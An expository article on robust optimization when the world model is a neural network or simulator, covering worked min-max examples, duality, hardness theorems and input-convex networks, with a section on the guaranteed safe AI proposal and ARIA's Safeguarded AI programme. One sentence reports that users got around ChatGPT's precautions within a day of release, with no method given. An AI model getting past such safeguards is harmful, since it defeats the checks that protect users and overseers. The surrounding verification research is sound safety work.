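# Robust optimization when the world model is a neural network or a simulator

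## Choosing a decision for the worst case of a learned or simulated model

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for choosing a decision before knowing every quantity that affects the outcome. The unknown might be next month's demand for a product, an error in a measurement, or the small difference between the setting an engineer computes and the setting a machine can physically hold. The planner specifies a set of possible values for the unknowns, then looks for the best decision that stays acceptable for every value in the set. The idea goes back to the worst-case decision theory of the 1950s. In *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) date the first published study to 1973. They contrast the method with stochastic optimization, which needs a probability distribution for the unknowns rather than only a set of possible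 values.

Researchers first developed robust optimization for problems in which a decision's consequences follow from a formula simple enough to analyze with algebra. Engineers now also predict consequences with trained neural networks and simulation programs, which make the worst case much harder to find.

### The problem in symbols

Write x for the decision, z for the uncertain parameter (whatever the planner does not know or control) and Z for the uncertainty set, the values of z against which the decision must hold. A world model is a function or program f that predicts what follows from x when the unknown takes the value z. Let f(x, z) be a single number, such as a predicted harm, that must not exceed a limit c. The robust problem is:

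minimize cost(x) subject to f(x, z) ≤ c for every z in Z.

Z usually contains infinitely many points, so that one line stands for infinitely many constraints on a finite number of decision variables. Mathematicians call such a problem semi-infinite. It has an equivalent form with one constraint, because all the values f(x, z) lie at or below c exactly when the largest of them does:

minimize cost(x) subject to φ(x) ≤ c, where φ(x) = max over z in Z of f(x, z).

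The problem now has two nested parts. The inner maximization finds the z that does the most harm for a fixed x, and the outer problem looks for the x whose worst case is least harmful. Diehl (2026), in the course slides *Robust Optimization*, interprets this as a game in which the planner chooses x first and an adversary, nature, chooses z after seeing x. The game is a way to keep track of the words "for every z", and of the fact that the worst z can differ from one decision to the next, without having to believe that nature is hostile.

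The same form covers an uncertain cost. The planner adds a variable t, minimizes t, and requires cost(x, z) − t ≤ 0 for every z.

Replacing "for every" with "max" moves the difficulty into φ. *Automatic scenario generation for efficient solution of robust optimal control problems* (2023) points out that φ need not be differentiable, because the worst z can jump from one part of Z to another as x changes, and φ has a kink where it jumps. A bigger difficulty is computing φ(x), even for one x, since this requires a global maximum over Z rather than a local one. With suitable convexity, duality avoids this problem by turning the infinite list of constraints into a finite one, the robust counterpart. *Global and Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Quadratic Programs* (2025) notes that most robust optimization methods require the uncertainty set or the inner maximization to be convex. Without such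 convexity, both theory and algorithms are less developed, according to *Semi-infinite Nonconvex Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2025).

### Networks and simulators as world models

A neural network is a function built from many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result s through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network's outputs match a set of data.

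Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, give two reasons for putting such a network inside an optimization problem. Sometimes the relationship is known only through data. In other cases a formula exists but is too difficult for the solver to handle, so engineers generate data from it and train a network to approximate it. Training adjusts the weights for a fixed set of inputs, and the planner then varies the inputs without changing the weights.

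A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its graph consists of flat facets joined at creases. Fang and Serra draw one with two inputs and five neurons that has 12 facets on the unit square, and the number of facets can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Maximizing over a single facet is easy, but the maximum could be on any of them.

A simulator is a program that applies rules step by step to compute consequences, such as how an epidemic spreads from day to day. The user picks x and z and runs the program to get f(x, z). The user may have no usable formula for f and no derivatives, and a single run may take hours.

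### A three-neuron example

A very small network already shows most of the difficulty. A planner chooses the strength x of some action, between 0 and 1, and wants it as large as possible. The unknown z lies between −1 and 1. The network predicts the harm

f(x, z) = ReLU(x − z) + 4 ReLU(x + z − 1) − ReLU(z),

which must stay at or below 1.8. In the notation above, the cost is −x, Z is the interval [−1, 1] and c is 1.8.

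Suppose first that the planner ignores the uncertainty and sets z = 0. Then f(x, 0) = x, so even full strength looks harmless and the planner picks x = 1. If z turns out to be 1, the predicted harm is 3.

To find the true worst case, fix x and follow f as z rises from −1 to 1. The term ReLU(x − z) falls with slope −1 until z = x and is flat afterwards. The term 4 ReLU(x + z − 1) is zero until z = 1 − x and then climbs with slope 4. The term −ReLU(z) is zero until z = 0 and then falls with slope −1. Adding these up, the total slope is −1 or −2 everywhere to the left of z = 1 − x, and 2 or 3 everywhere to the right. So f goes down and then up, and its maximum must be at one of the two ends. At z = −1 the harm is 1 + x, and at z = 1 it is 4x − 1, which gives

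φ(x) = max(1 + x, 4x − 1).

The condition 1 + x ≤ 1.8 allows x up to 0.8, while 4x − 1 ≤ 1.8 allows x only up to 0.7. Both must hold, so the largest safe action is x = 0.7.

| x | harm at z = −1 | harm at z = 0 | harm at z = 1 | worst case | within 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | yes |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | yes |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 | no |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | no |

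Diehl proves that checking the corners of Z is enough when Z is a polytope (a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners) and f is convex in z. This f is not convex, because its slope at z = 0 drops from −1 to −2 for any x strictly between 0 and 1, and the slope of a convex function never drops. Checking the ends of Z is enough here only because f happens to be valley-shaped. Anyone can verify that shape by hand for three neurons and one unknown, but not for thousands of neurons and dozens of unknowns.

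### What lower and upper bounds are good for

The value of f at any single z in Z is a lower bound on the worst case φ(x), and so is the largest of a million such values. A sound upper bound is a number proved to be at least as large as φ(x), and the proof has to cover all of Z at once.

If a lower bound exceeds c, some known z breaks the constraint and the planner can reject x for good. A lower bound at or below c is inconclusive, since the search may have missed a worse z. An upper bound at or below c certifies x. If the upper bound is above c, x may be unsafe or the bound may just be loose.

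In the example, x = 0.75 is unsafe because z = 1 gives a harm of 2.0. A tester who tried only z = −1 would get 1.75 and wrongly pass the decision. Deleting the term −ReLU(z), which can only lower the harm, gives a crude upper bound. The remaining function is convex in z, so its maximum is at an endpoint and equals the larger of 1 + x and 4x. For x = 0.4 the bound is 1.6, which certifies the decision as safe. For x = 0.6 the bound is 2.4, which is too high to certify the decision, even though the true worst case is only 1.6.

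A loose upper bound reduces performance. A planner who relies on this one stops at x = 0.45 even though 0.7 was feasible. Mistaking a lower bound for the worst case is unsafe, and optimization makes the error worse because the outer problem pushes x as far as the checks permit. A planner who checks only z = −1 finds that everything up to 0.8 passes, chooses 0.8, and faces a harm of 2.2 at z = 1. For this reason, Diehl calls the version of the problem with a sampled list of z values "too optimistic". If the planner replaces φ with a conservative upper bound, every decision they accept is also feasible in the exact problem.

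### Guaranteed safe AI

In AI safety, the question arises in a proposal called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with three components: a world model describing how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification stating which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model. If x is a plan and f(x, z) ≤ c is the specification, the verifier must produce an upper bound on φ(x). The proposal also includes the "for every z" condition. For things too complicated to predict, above all people, it suggests that the world model contain a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check the specification for each one.

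"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and a program that automatically generates inputs to make the system fail is at level 4. Level 7 includes adversarial gradient methods and requires that the search would eventually cover every input. A sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9. The paper argues that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, a cut-off that roughly separates methods that give lower bounds from those that give upper bounds. Its evidence against relying on tests includes ChatGPT, whose precautions users got around within a day of release despite months of evaluation. The paper also grades world models from 0 to 5, and a trained black-box simulator gets only level 1, so even a perfect verifier would be limited by an opaque neural world model.

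The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme in this area, which Dalrymple directed at first. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists £59m in funding. In its 2024 thesis, the programme aimed to demonstrate AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had called off the selection of a dedicated machine-learning team because frontier models had improved faster than he expected and he now thought many of the needed capabilities would arrive anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second call for applications in cyber-physical systems (software that controls physical equipment) and put £22m into eight cybersecurity projects.

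Nora Ammann, who has taken over as director, set out the revised plan in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18m moved from machine learning to building tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and still includes verifying neural networks. Ammann concedes that it may be intractable to find a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and looks instead to learned certificates, which are hard to find but much easier to check.

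### The model and the world

Any certificate of this kind applies only to the model's predictions, and only for z values in Z. Gorissen and colleagues list as a basic assumption of the field that the planner is responsible for the consequences if and only if the actual data fall inside the uncertainty set. In the example, x = 0.7 is safe for every z up to 1, but the network predicts a harm of 2.4 at z = 1.2.

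The network can also be wrong inside Z. If the real harm never differs from the prediction by more than some ε, the planner can restore the guarantee by lowering the limit from c to c − ε. With ε = 0.2, the limit in the example becomes 1.6 and the largest safe action shrinks to 0.6. However, ε is hard to determine. In theory, there are networks that approximate a given function to any chosen accuracy, but Fang and Serra caution that training algorithms have limited theoretical guarantees. Test data does not supply ε either, because the largest error found on a finite set of points is only a lower bound on the maximum error.

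Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a plan proved safe in the model over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. For δ = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That seems right. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a model can be good enough to plan with but still be one that nobody can audit.

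### Four responses to a hard inner problem

A planner who cannot compute the worst case φ(x) directly can restrict the neural network so that the inner maximization stays easy, although the network can then represent fewer relationships. Another option is adversarial search, which looks for a harmful z by gradient ascent, local search or random trials. This gives lower bounds on φ(x) and concrete bad cases to plan against. The planner can also compute sound upper bounds. Loose bounds are quick to compute, but exact ones may require an impractical amount of computation.

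The remaining option is to draw values of z at random, choose the best decision for that sample, and accept a small probability that a new z violates the constraint. Gorissen and colleagues recommend sampling only when the probability distribution of z is known, a requirement that robust optimization was meant to avoid.

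## How duality removes the worst case, and why a neural network defeats it

Each of these responses compensates for structure that a neural network usually lacks. When a problem has this structure, duality replaces the inner maximization with a few extra variables and ordinary constraints, which removes the need to search for the worst z.

### A linear constraint, step by step

Suppose the planner must satisfy

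(a + Pz)ᵀx ≤ b for every z in Z.

Here x and z are vectors (lists of numbers), a holds the nominal coefficients, and the matrix P determines how much each unknown changes each coefficient. Let Z be a polyhedron, the set of all z that satisfy the linear inequalities Dz + q ≥ 0. Gorissen and colleagues derive the robust counterpart in three steps.

The first step isolates the worst case. Since aᵀx does not depend on z, the constraint is equivalent to

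aᵀx + max{(Pᵀx)ᵀz : Dz + q ≥ 0} ≤ b.

For a fixed x, the maximum is a linear program, meaning that both the objective and the constraints are linear.

The second step replaces this linear program with its dual. Take any vector w of nonnegative numbers, one for each inequality defining Z, with Dᵀw = −Pᵀx. For every z in Z,

(Pᵀx)ᵀz = −wᵀDz ≤ qᵀw,

because Dz ≥ −q and w has no negative entries. So every such w gives an upper bound qᵀw on the maximum, a fact called weak duality. Finding the smallest of these bounds is the dual problem. For linear programs with a finite maximum, the smallest bound equals the maximum, which is strong duality. The constraint becomes

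aᵀx + min{qᵀw : Dᵀw = −Pᵀx, w ≥ 0} ≤ b.

The third step drops the word "min". The smallest of several numbers lies below a limit exactly when at least one of them does. So x is robust if and only if some w satisfies

aᵀx + qᵀw ≤ b, Dᵀw = −Pᵀx, w ≥ 0.

Duality replaces "for every z" with "for some w", and a solver can choose w at the same time as x. The vector w is a certificate that takes only a few multiplications to check. It doesn't have to be the best one, because a poor w only makes the constraint look tighter than it is.

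The new constraints are linear in x and w, so a linear program remains a linear program. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses essentially the same method as a template for three kinds of polyhedra. The counterpart also stays small. A box with 30 unknowns has more than a billion corners but only 60 inequalities, so it needs only 60 dual variables.

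For an example with numbers, take

(1 + 0.2z₁)x₁ + (2 + 0.5z₂)x₂ ≤ 10,

with x₁ and x₂ nonnegative and both unknowns between −1 and 1. The uncertain part is 0.2x₁z₁ + 0.5x₂z₂. Each unknown has two inequalities, 1 − z ≥ 0 and 1 + z ≥ 0, so there are four dual variables. They must satisfy w₁ − w₂ = 0.2x₁ and w₃ − w₄ = 0.5x₂, and the bound is their sum. The sum is smallest when w₂ = w₄ = 0, which gives

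1.2x₁ + 2.5x₂ ≤ 10.

The decision x = (5, 1) has a worst case of 8.5. Choosing w = (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) gives a bound of 9.5, which still proves the decision safe.

The box lets both coefficients take their worst values at once. If the planner knows that the absolute values of z₁ and z₂ add up to at most 1, the most harmful z spends the whole allowance on one unknown, and the counterpart is

x₁ + 2x₂ + max(0.2x₁, 0.5x₂) ≤ 10.

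This is the same as two linear constraints, 1.2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 10 and x₁ + 2.5x₂ ≤ 10. The table shows how large x₂ can be when x₁ is fixed at 5.

| Uncertainty set | Left-hand side, which must not exceed 10 | Largest x₂ when x₁ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty, z = 0 | x₁ + 2x₂ | 2.5 |
| Absolute values add up to at most 1 (diamond) | x₁ + 2x₂ + max(0.2x₁, 0.5x₂) | 2.0 |
| Squares add up to at most 1 (disc) | x₁ + 2x₂ + √((0.2x₁)² + (0.5x₂)²) | 1.82 |
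| Both between −1 and 1 (box) | 1.2x₁ + 2.5x₂ | 1.6 |

The disc is not a polyhedron, so its counterpart requires a version of duality for curved sets and contains a square root.

### From linear to concave

Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial (2012), in *Deriving robust counterparts of nonlinear uncertain inequalities*, extend the method to constraints that are concave in z. A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line joining two of its points. Their formula has two ingredients. The support function of Z is

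δ*(v) = max{vᵀz : z in Z},

and the concave conjugate of f is

f_*(x, v) = min over z of {vᵀz − f(x, z)},

where z ranges over every value for which f is defined, inside Z or not (if there is no smallest value, the greatest lower bound takes its place). In the notation of the robust problem, the result is

φ(x) = min over v of {δ*(v) − f_*(x, v)}.

As before, the planner can drop the "min" and ask for a single v with δ*(v) − f_*(x, v) ≤ c.

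Geometrically, v is the slope of a flat sheet held above the graph of f. The number −f_*(x, v) is the lowest height, measured at z = 0, at which a sheet with that slope stays on or above the graph everywhere. Adding δ*(v) gives the sheet's maximum height over Z. The graph never rises above the sheet, so this maximum is an upper bound on the worst case for every v. If f is concave, some sheet touches the graph at the worst z and is no higher anywhere else in Z, so the smallest bound over all v equals the worst case.

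For example, if f(x, z) = 2xz − z² with z between −1 and 1, the worst case at x = 1.5 is 2, which occurs at z = 1. The formula gives |v| + (3 − v)²/4 for slope v. At v = 0 this is 2.25, and at v = 1 it equals the worst case, 2.

The support function depends only on Z and the conjugate only on f, so Ben-Tal and colleagues can tabulate the two separately and combine any set with any function.

Concavity in z guarantees that a touching sheet exists. The formula also requires Z to be convex, so that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. This does not restrict the method when the constraint is linear in z, because filling in the gaps of Z does not change the maximum. Gorissen and colleagues warn that it can change the maximum when the constraint is nonlinear. For example, if z can only be −1 or 1, the worst case of −z² is −1, but filling in the interval admits z = 0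 and raises the worst case to 0. The nominal value of z must also lie properly inside the region where f is defined, which rules out cases where only a vertical sheet would touch.

The formula for φ(x) is correct even if f is not convex in x, but convexity in x helps the planner solve the outer problem. If f is convex in x for every z, the new constraint is convex in x and v together, so with a convex cost, any locally best decision is also globally best. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that for many combinations of sets and functions, standard algorithms then solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

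These requirements can clash even for simple formulas. If a machine carries out x + z instead of the chosen x, the harm is f(x + z), which curves the same way in x as in z because it depends only on their sum. It can therefore be convex in x and concave in z only if f is linear.

### When the constraint is not concave in the unknown

If f is convex in z, Diehl's check of the corners still gives the exact worst case. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022) states this as a reformulation with one constraint per corner. The number of corners of a box doubles with each added unknown, but some problems don't need a constraint for every corner. If the harm is a sum of convex functions of one unknown each, each unknown's worst value is at one end of its range, whatever the other unknowns are, and Ben-Tal and colleagues need only two inequalities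 per unknown.

Otherwise, the usual approach is a safe approximation. Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues describe one, called reformulation-perspectification, in *An exact method for a class of robust nonlinear optimization problems*. A convex function is the maximum of the planes that never rise above it, so the method treats the choice of plane as a second unknown, u. The constraint is then linear except for products of z and u. The method replaces each product with a new variable and multiplies the inequalities for z by those for u, which gives inequalities that every true product satisfies. The resulting convex set contains all the true products and some values that no allowed z and u can produce. Dualizing over this larger set gives constraints at least as strict as the exact ones.

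*Robust counterparts of inequalities containing sums of maxima of linear functions* (2015) reports that researchers often use a conservative reformulation of such sums without mentioning that it is conservative. The running example without its last term, ReLU(x − z) + 4 ReLU(x + z − 1), is a sum of this type. Bounding each term by its own worst case gives (1 + x) + 4x, which is 3.0 at x = 0.4. The true maximum there is 1.6, because the two terms peak at opposite ends of z's interval.

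If f is neither convex nor concave in z, exact counterparts are available only for special forms. When f is a sum of terms, each a function of x times a function of z, Ben-Tal and colleagues treat the functions of z as new unknowns, which makes the constraint linear in them. They then replace the curved set of possible values of these unknowns with its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. This works if the hull can be described, as it can for a quadratic function over an ellipsoid. Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues combine branch and bound with a cutting-set method to solve another family exactly, in which f is a sum of products of a linear and a concave function of z.

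### Where a ReLU network falls

A ReLU bends upward, so it adds an upward bend to f when its output weight is positive and a downward bend when the weight is negative. Trained networks generally contain both. The running example, f(x, z) = ReLU(x − z) + 4 ReLU(x + z − 1) − ReLU(z), is not convex in z because its slope drops at z = 0, as shown earlier. It is not concave in z either, because its slope rises at z = x and z = 1 − x. It happens to be convex in x, because both neurons containing x have positive weights. A larger network would usually not be convex in x, so the outer problem would be difficult even for a planner who could compute φ exactly.

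*Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues, 2021) describes this mixture of convexity and concavity as a major obstacle to using robust optimization on neural networks. The paper gets around it by splitting each layer into a convex part and a concave part. For diamond-shaped uncertainty sets, this gives a provable upper bound that requires taking a maximum over only twice as many points as the network has inputs.

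A similar split improves the crude bound for the three-neuron network. The concave part is −ReLU(z), and for any number s between 0 and 1 it lies on or below the line −sz. Replacing it with that line leaves a convex function, whose maximum is at one of the ends:

φ(x) ≤ max(1 + x + s, 4x − s).

Setting s = 0 reproduces the earlier bound, which certified decisions only up to x = 0.45. For x above 1/3, the best choice is s = (3x − 1)/2, and the bound becomes (1 + 5x)/2. The new bound certifies decisions up to x = 0.52, still well below the true limit of 0.7.

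### The gap and the concave envelope

Weak duality holds even when f is not concave. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that a pair (x, v) that satisfies the dual constraint therefore still proves x robust. But the best bound may now exceed the true worst case, by an amount called the duality gap.

In the example, the size of the gap depends on the range of z over which f is defined. If z can be any real number, the network's graph rises without limit in both directions, so no straight line stays above it and the dual bound is infinite.

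Suppose instead that f is defined only from −2 to 2, while Z is still the interval from −1 to 1. At x = 0.7 the network predicts 2.7 at z = −2 and 4.8 at z = 2. The best line passes through these two points, and its maximum over Z is 4.275. The true worst case is 1.8, so this bound is valid but too loose to be a useful certificate.

If f is defined only on Z, the gap disappears. The best line joins the harms at the two ends, 1.7 and 1.8, and its maximum is exactly 1.8. But the problem is no easier, because calculating the conjugate at v = 0 now means maximizing f over Z, which is what the planner was trying to avoid.

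This line is the concave envelope of f over Z, the lowest concave function that lies on or above f. For any x between 0 and 1 its height is 2.5x + (1.5x − 1)z. Replacing a function with its envelope never changes the maximum. A level sheet at height φ(x) is concave and lies above f, so the envelope cannot rise higher than that. Dualizing the envelope gives

2.5x + |1.5x − 1| ≤ 1.8,

which is equivalent to 1 + x ≤ 1.8 and 4x − 1 ≤ 1.8 and leads back to x = 0.7.

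Duality is therefore exact once the envelope is known. In this example, finding the envelope required checking that the graph stays below the line between its endpoints. A general shortcut is unlikely, because a fast method for computing envelopes of neural networks would also be a fast way to find their worst cases, since the envelope is concave and so comparatively easy to maximize.

A neural network's set of possible outputs is generally nonconvex even if the set of inputs is convex, so practical verifiers enclose it in a larger convex set, for example by replacing each ReLU with linear inequalities (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations*).

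### What the hardness theorems prove

Complexity theory explains why nobody has found an exact and efficient substitute for duality here. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast (polynomial-time) method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems.

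The relevant problem is to decide whether some input in a given region leads to an output in another given region. If the output region is "harm above c", this means deciding whether some z breaks the constraint. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found errors in the proof, though they did not doubt the result. One component was meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1 but accepted everything in between. They repaired the proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

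The construction encodes a logic puzzle. Each unknown zᵢ lies between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. Two neurons per unknown compute |zᵢ − ½|, and the sum of these terms over n unknowns reaches n/2 only if every zᵢ is 0 or 1. One more neuron for each condition subtracts a penalty. For the condition "z₁ or z₂ or not z₃", the penalty is ReLU(z₃ − z₁ − z₂), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network's maximum is therefore n/2 exactly when some assignment satisfies all the conditions. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

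Each half of this network would be easy to handle alone, but their combination is hard. The first sum is convex and reaches its maximum at every corner of the box. The subtracted penalties are concave, so duality would handle them.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem is NP-complete even for narrow ReLU networks, with four inputs and at most four neurons per layer, provided that the number of layers can grow. With six neurons per layer, it remains hard for smooth activation functions such as tanh, even if the verifier only has to distinguish outputs within a tolerance δ of the forbidden region from outputs that all stay more than 2δ away. They also consider a network applied repeatedly to its own output, as when a planner uses a world model that predicts one step at a time. If the number of steps is unlimited, whether the system ever reaches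 a forbidden region is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly for every such network.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is NP-hard even to approximate the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor. The paper also shows that it is hard to decide whether a network's output is ever positive. An estimate within a fixed factor of the maximum would be enough to decide this, because it would be zero exactly when the maximum was zero.

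Froese and colleagues also examine the obvious exact method, which visits every region where the network is linear. With one hidden layer of n neurons and d unknowns, there can be on the order of nᵈ regions, or 10²⁰ for 100 neurons and 10 unknowns. If satisfiability puzzles take exponential time, as complexity theorists commonly assume, any algorithm's running time must grow at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to d.

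No polynomial-time method can convert every ReLU constraint into an equivalent linear program unless P = NP. Such a method would convert the logic network's constraint into a linear program, and solving that program would show in polynomial time whether the puzzle has a solution.

### Why a particular network may still be manageable

These theorems concern the hardest networks in a class, and they don't establish that a network trained on data is among them. Sälzer and Lange observe that practical networks easily meet the structural conditions for hardness, such as having a hidden layer and weights of both signs. We therefore can't rule out a hard case by looking at the architecture, but meeting these conditions doesn't by itself make a network hard.

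The difficulty of the problem depends largely on how many neurons can switch between zero and positive output as z varies over Z. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, because choosing a state for each neuron turns the network into a linear function, and k neurons have at most 2ᵏ combinations of states. A neuron that never switches over Z needs no such choice. In the example with x = 0.7, if the planner knows that z lies between 0.35 and 0.65, all three neurons stay active, f equals 2z − 0.5 throughout, and linear duality gives the exact worst case of 0.8. A network with thousands of neurons may therefore be tractable over a small uncertainty set, where only a few of them switch, but intractable over a larger one.

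### A simulator has no formula to dualize

The planner can write down the inner maximization for a neural network, because every weight is known, but not for a simulator that can only be run. Calculating the simulator's concave conjugate for a single slope v means minimizing vᵀz − f(x, z) over all permitted z, and each trial value of z requires another run. If the search misses the true minimum, the resulting "bound" may lie below the worst case, and the planner may certify an unsafe decision as safe.

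More runs alone cannot fix this, because they give only lower bounds on the worst case. An upper bound needs additional information, such as a proven limit on how fast the output can change with z. Replacing the simulator with a trained network provides a formula, but it brings back the nonconvex inner problem and adds the unknown model error ε.

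## Models restricted so that duality still applies

A planner who trains the world model can choose an architecture without the upward bends in z that prevent duality from applying, build the model as a maximum of concave pieces, or penalize changes in z heavily enough to outweigh those bends. Each choice leaves an inner problem that a solver can handle, but lowers accuracy, increases size or reduces the amount of uncertainty covered.

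### Networks that are concave in the unknown

Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, describe a network whose output is convex in its inputs. Each hidden layer computes

hₖ₊₁ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ + Sₖz + bₖ),

where hₖ is the output of the layer before. The matrix Wₖ, which connects one layer to the next, may contain no negative numbers. Each neuron then takes a nonnegative weighted sum of convex functions, which is convex, and ReLU preserves convexity because it is itself convex and never decreases. The matrix Sₖ feeds z directly into every layer. Its entries can have either sign, since they add only a linear term.

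A worst-case calculation maximizes harm over z, so the model of harm should be concave in z rather than convex. The planner therefore trains a convex network g to predict the negative of the harm and uses f = −g. Finding the largest harm then means minimizing g, which is a linear program whenever Z is a polyhedron. The program replaces each ReLU equation with two inequalities, hₖ₊₁ ≥ Wₖhₖ + Sₖz + bₖ and hₖ₊₁ ≥ 0. These also allow hidden values that are too large, but with nonnegative weights a larger hidden value can never lower the output, so the minimum is exact.

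For example, reverse the signs of the first two neurons of the running example and add 3x:

f(x, z) = 3x − ReLU(x − z) − 4 ReLU(x + z − 1).

For any number λ between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − z) is at least λ(x − z), and 4 ReLU(x + z − 1) is at least λ(x + z − 1). Adding the two makes z cancel, which leaves

f(x, z) ≤ 3x − λ(2x − 1) for every z.

For x above ½, the best choice is λ = 1. The bound is then 1 + x, and the harm reaches it at z = 1 − x. The planner can therefore use the solver to find a pair (x, λ) with 3x − λ(2x − 1) ≤ 1.8, which allows x up to 0.8. Here λ is a dual variable. A deeper network has one dual variable for each neuron, plus one for each inequality defining Z. *Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the set of all optimal values of the dual variables also gives all of the network's slopes at a kink.

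The new constraint is nonlinear because it contains the product λx, and in larger problems such products make the outer problem nonconvex. The planner can avoid these products by using a model of the form a(x) − g(z), where a and g are input-convex networks. The robust counterpart is then linear, but the worst z is the same for every decision. Amos and colleagues also propose a partially convex design in which some inputs pass through unrestricted layers. If x is one of those inputs, the inner problem is still a linear program for each fixed x, but the outer problem can be as hard to solve as with any other network.

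Amos and colleagues considered the linear program impractical because it has a variable for every neuron and standard solvers do not use the graphics hardware that runs networks quickly. This objection has little force for small networks. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Input Convex Neural Network as a Surrogate in Stability-Constrained Optimization*, used a network with hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons in the problem of scheduling power stations over 24 hours. The network is convex in the decision, and the schedule must keep the network's output on the safe side of a threshold. They compared the linear program with a mixed-integer program, which adds a yes-or-no variable for each neuron to record whether it is active.

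| Formulation | Time, 14-bus grid | Time, 118-bus grid | Unstable periods, 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stability constraint | 0.46 s | 32.6 s | 26.67% |
| Output at most the threshold, linear program | 0.93 s | 30.4 s | 0% |
| Output at most the threshold, mixed-integer program | 2.13 s | 47.0 s | 0% |
| Output at least the threshold, mixed-integer program | 18.62 s | 3,612 s | 5.56% |

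On the larger grid, the linear program took no longer than scheduling without a neural network, although the stable schedules cost about 17% more. Reversing the inequality makes the safe set nonconvex. The solver then found a feasible schedule within its one-hour limit for only 70% of the samples, and the last row of the table averages only those samples. Direction also matters when z is unknown, because the inner maximization becomes hard again if the network is convex in z.

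### What the restriction does to accuracy

*Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024) notes that an input-convex network with enough layers and neurons can approximate any convex function as closely as desired. The accuracy lost by restricting the model therefore depends on how far the true harm is from being concave in z.

Requiring the model to be concave in z makes it very inaccurate for the original three-neuron example. At x = 0.7 the harm is 1.7 at z = −1, falls to 0.1 at z = 0.3 and rises to 1.8 at z = 1. A concave function cannot fall and then rise, so every concave approximation is wrong by at least 0.83 somewhere. The one with the smallest maximum error predicts a worst case of 0.97, when the true worst case is 1.8. A planner who used it would badly underestimate the harm, even after solving the inner problem exactly.

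Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026), in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation*, suggest a quick test before restricting the model to be input-convex. The planner trains a small ordinary network and a small input-convex network on the data, then a second input-convex network on the same data with the sign reversed. If either input-convex network is nearly as accurate as the ordinary one on held-out data, the relationship is probably close enough to convex or concave. They report that input-convex networks matched ordinary ones in accuracy in case studies on food aid, oil-well routing and wine blending, but they recommend the method only where the underlying function is roughly convex or concave.

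Amos and colleagues got more mixed results. They trained networks to fill in the missing half of a face photograph by minimizing the network's output. With the same gradient-descent method, the convex network had a mean squared error of 872.0, about 2.5% higher than the unrestricted version's 850.9. A better optimization method lowered the convex network's error to 833.0. In simulated robot control, a network that was concave in the robot's actions earned a reward of 3,823 on one running task, against 2,910 for a standard method, but only 298 against 1,604 on a walking task. The competing methods differed in more than convexity, so these rewards don't isolate its effect.

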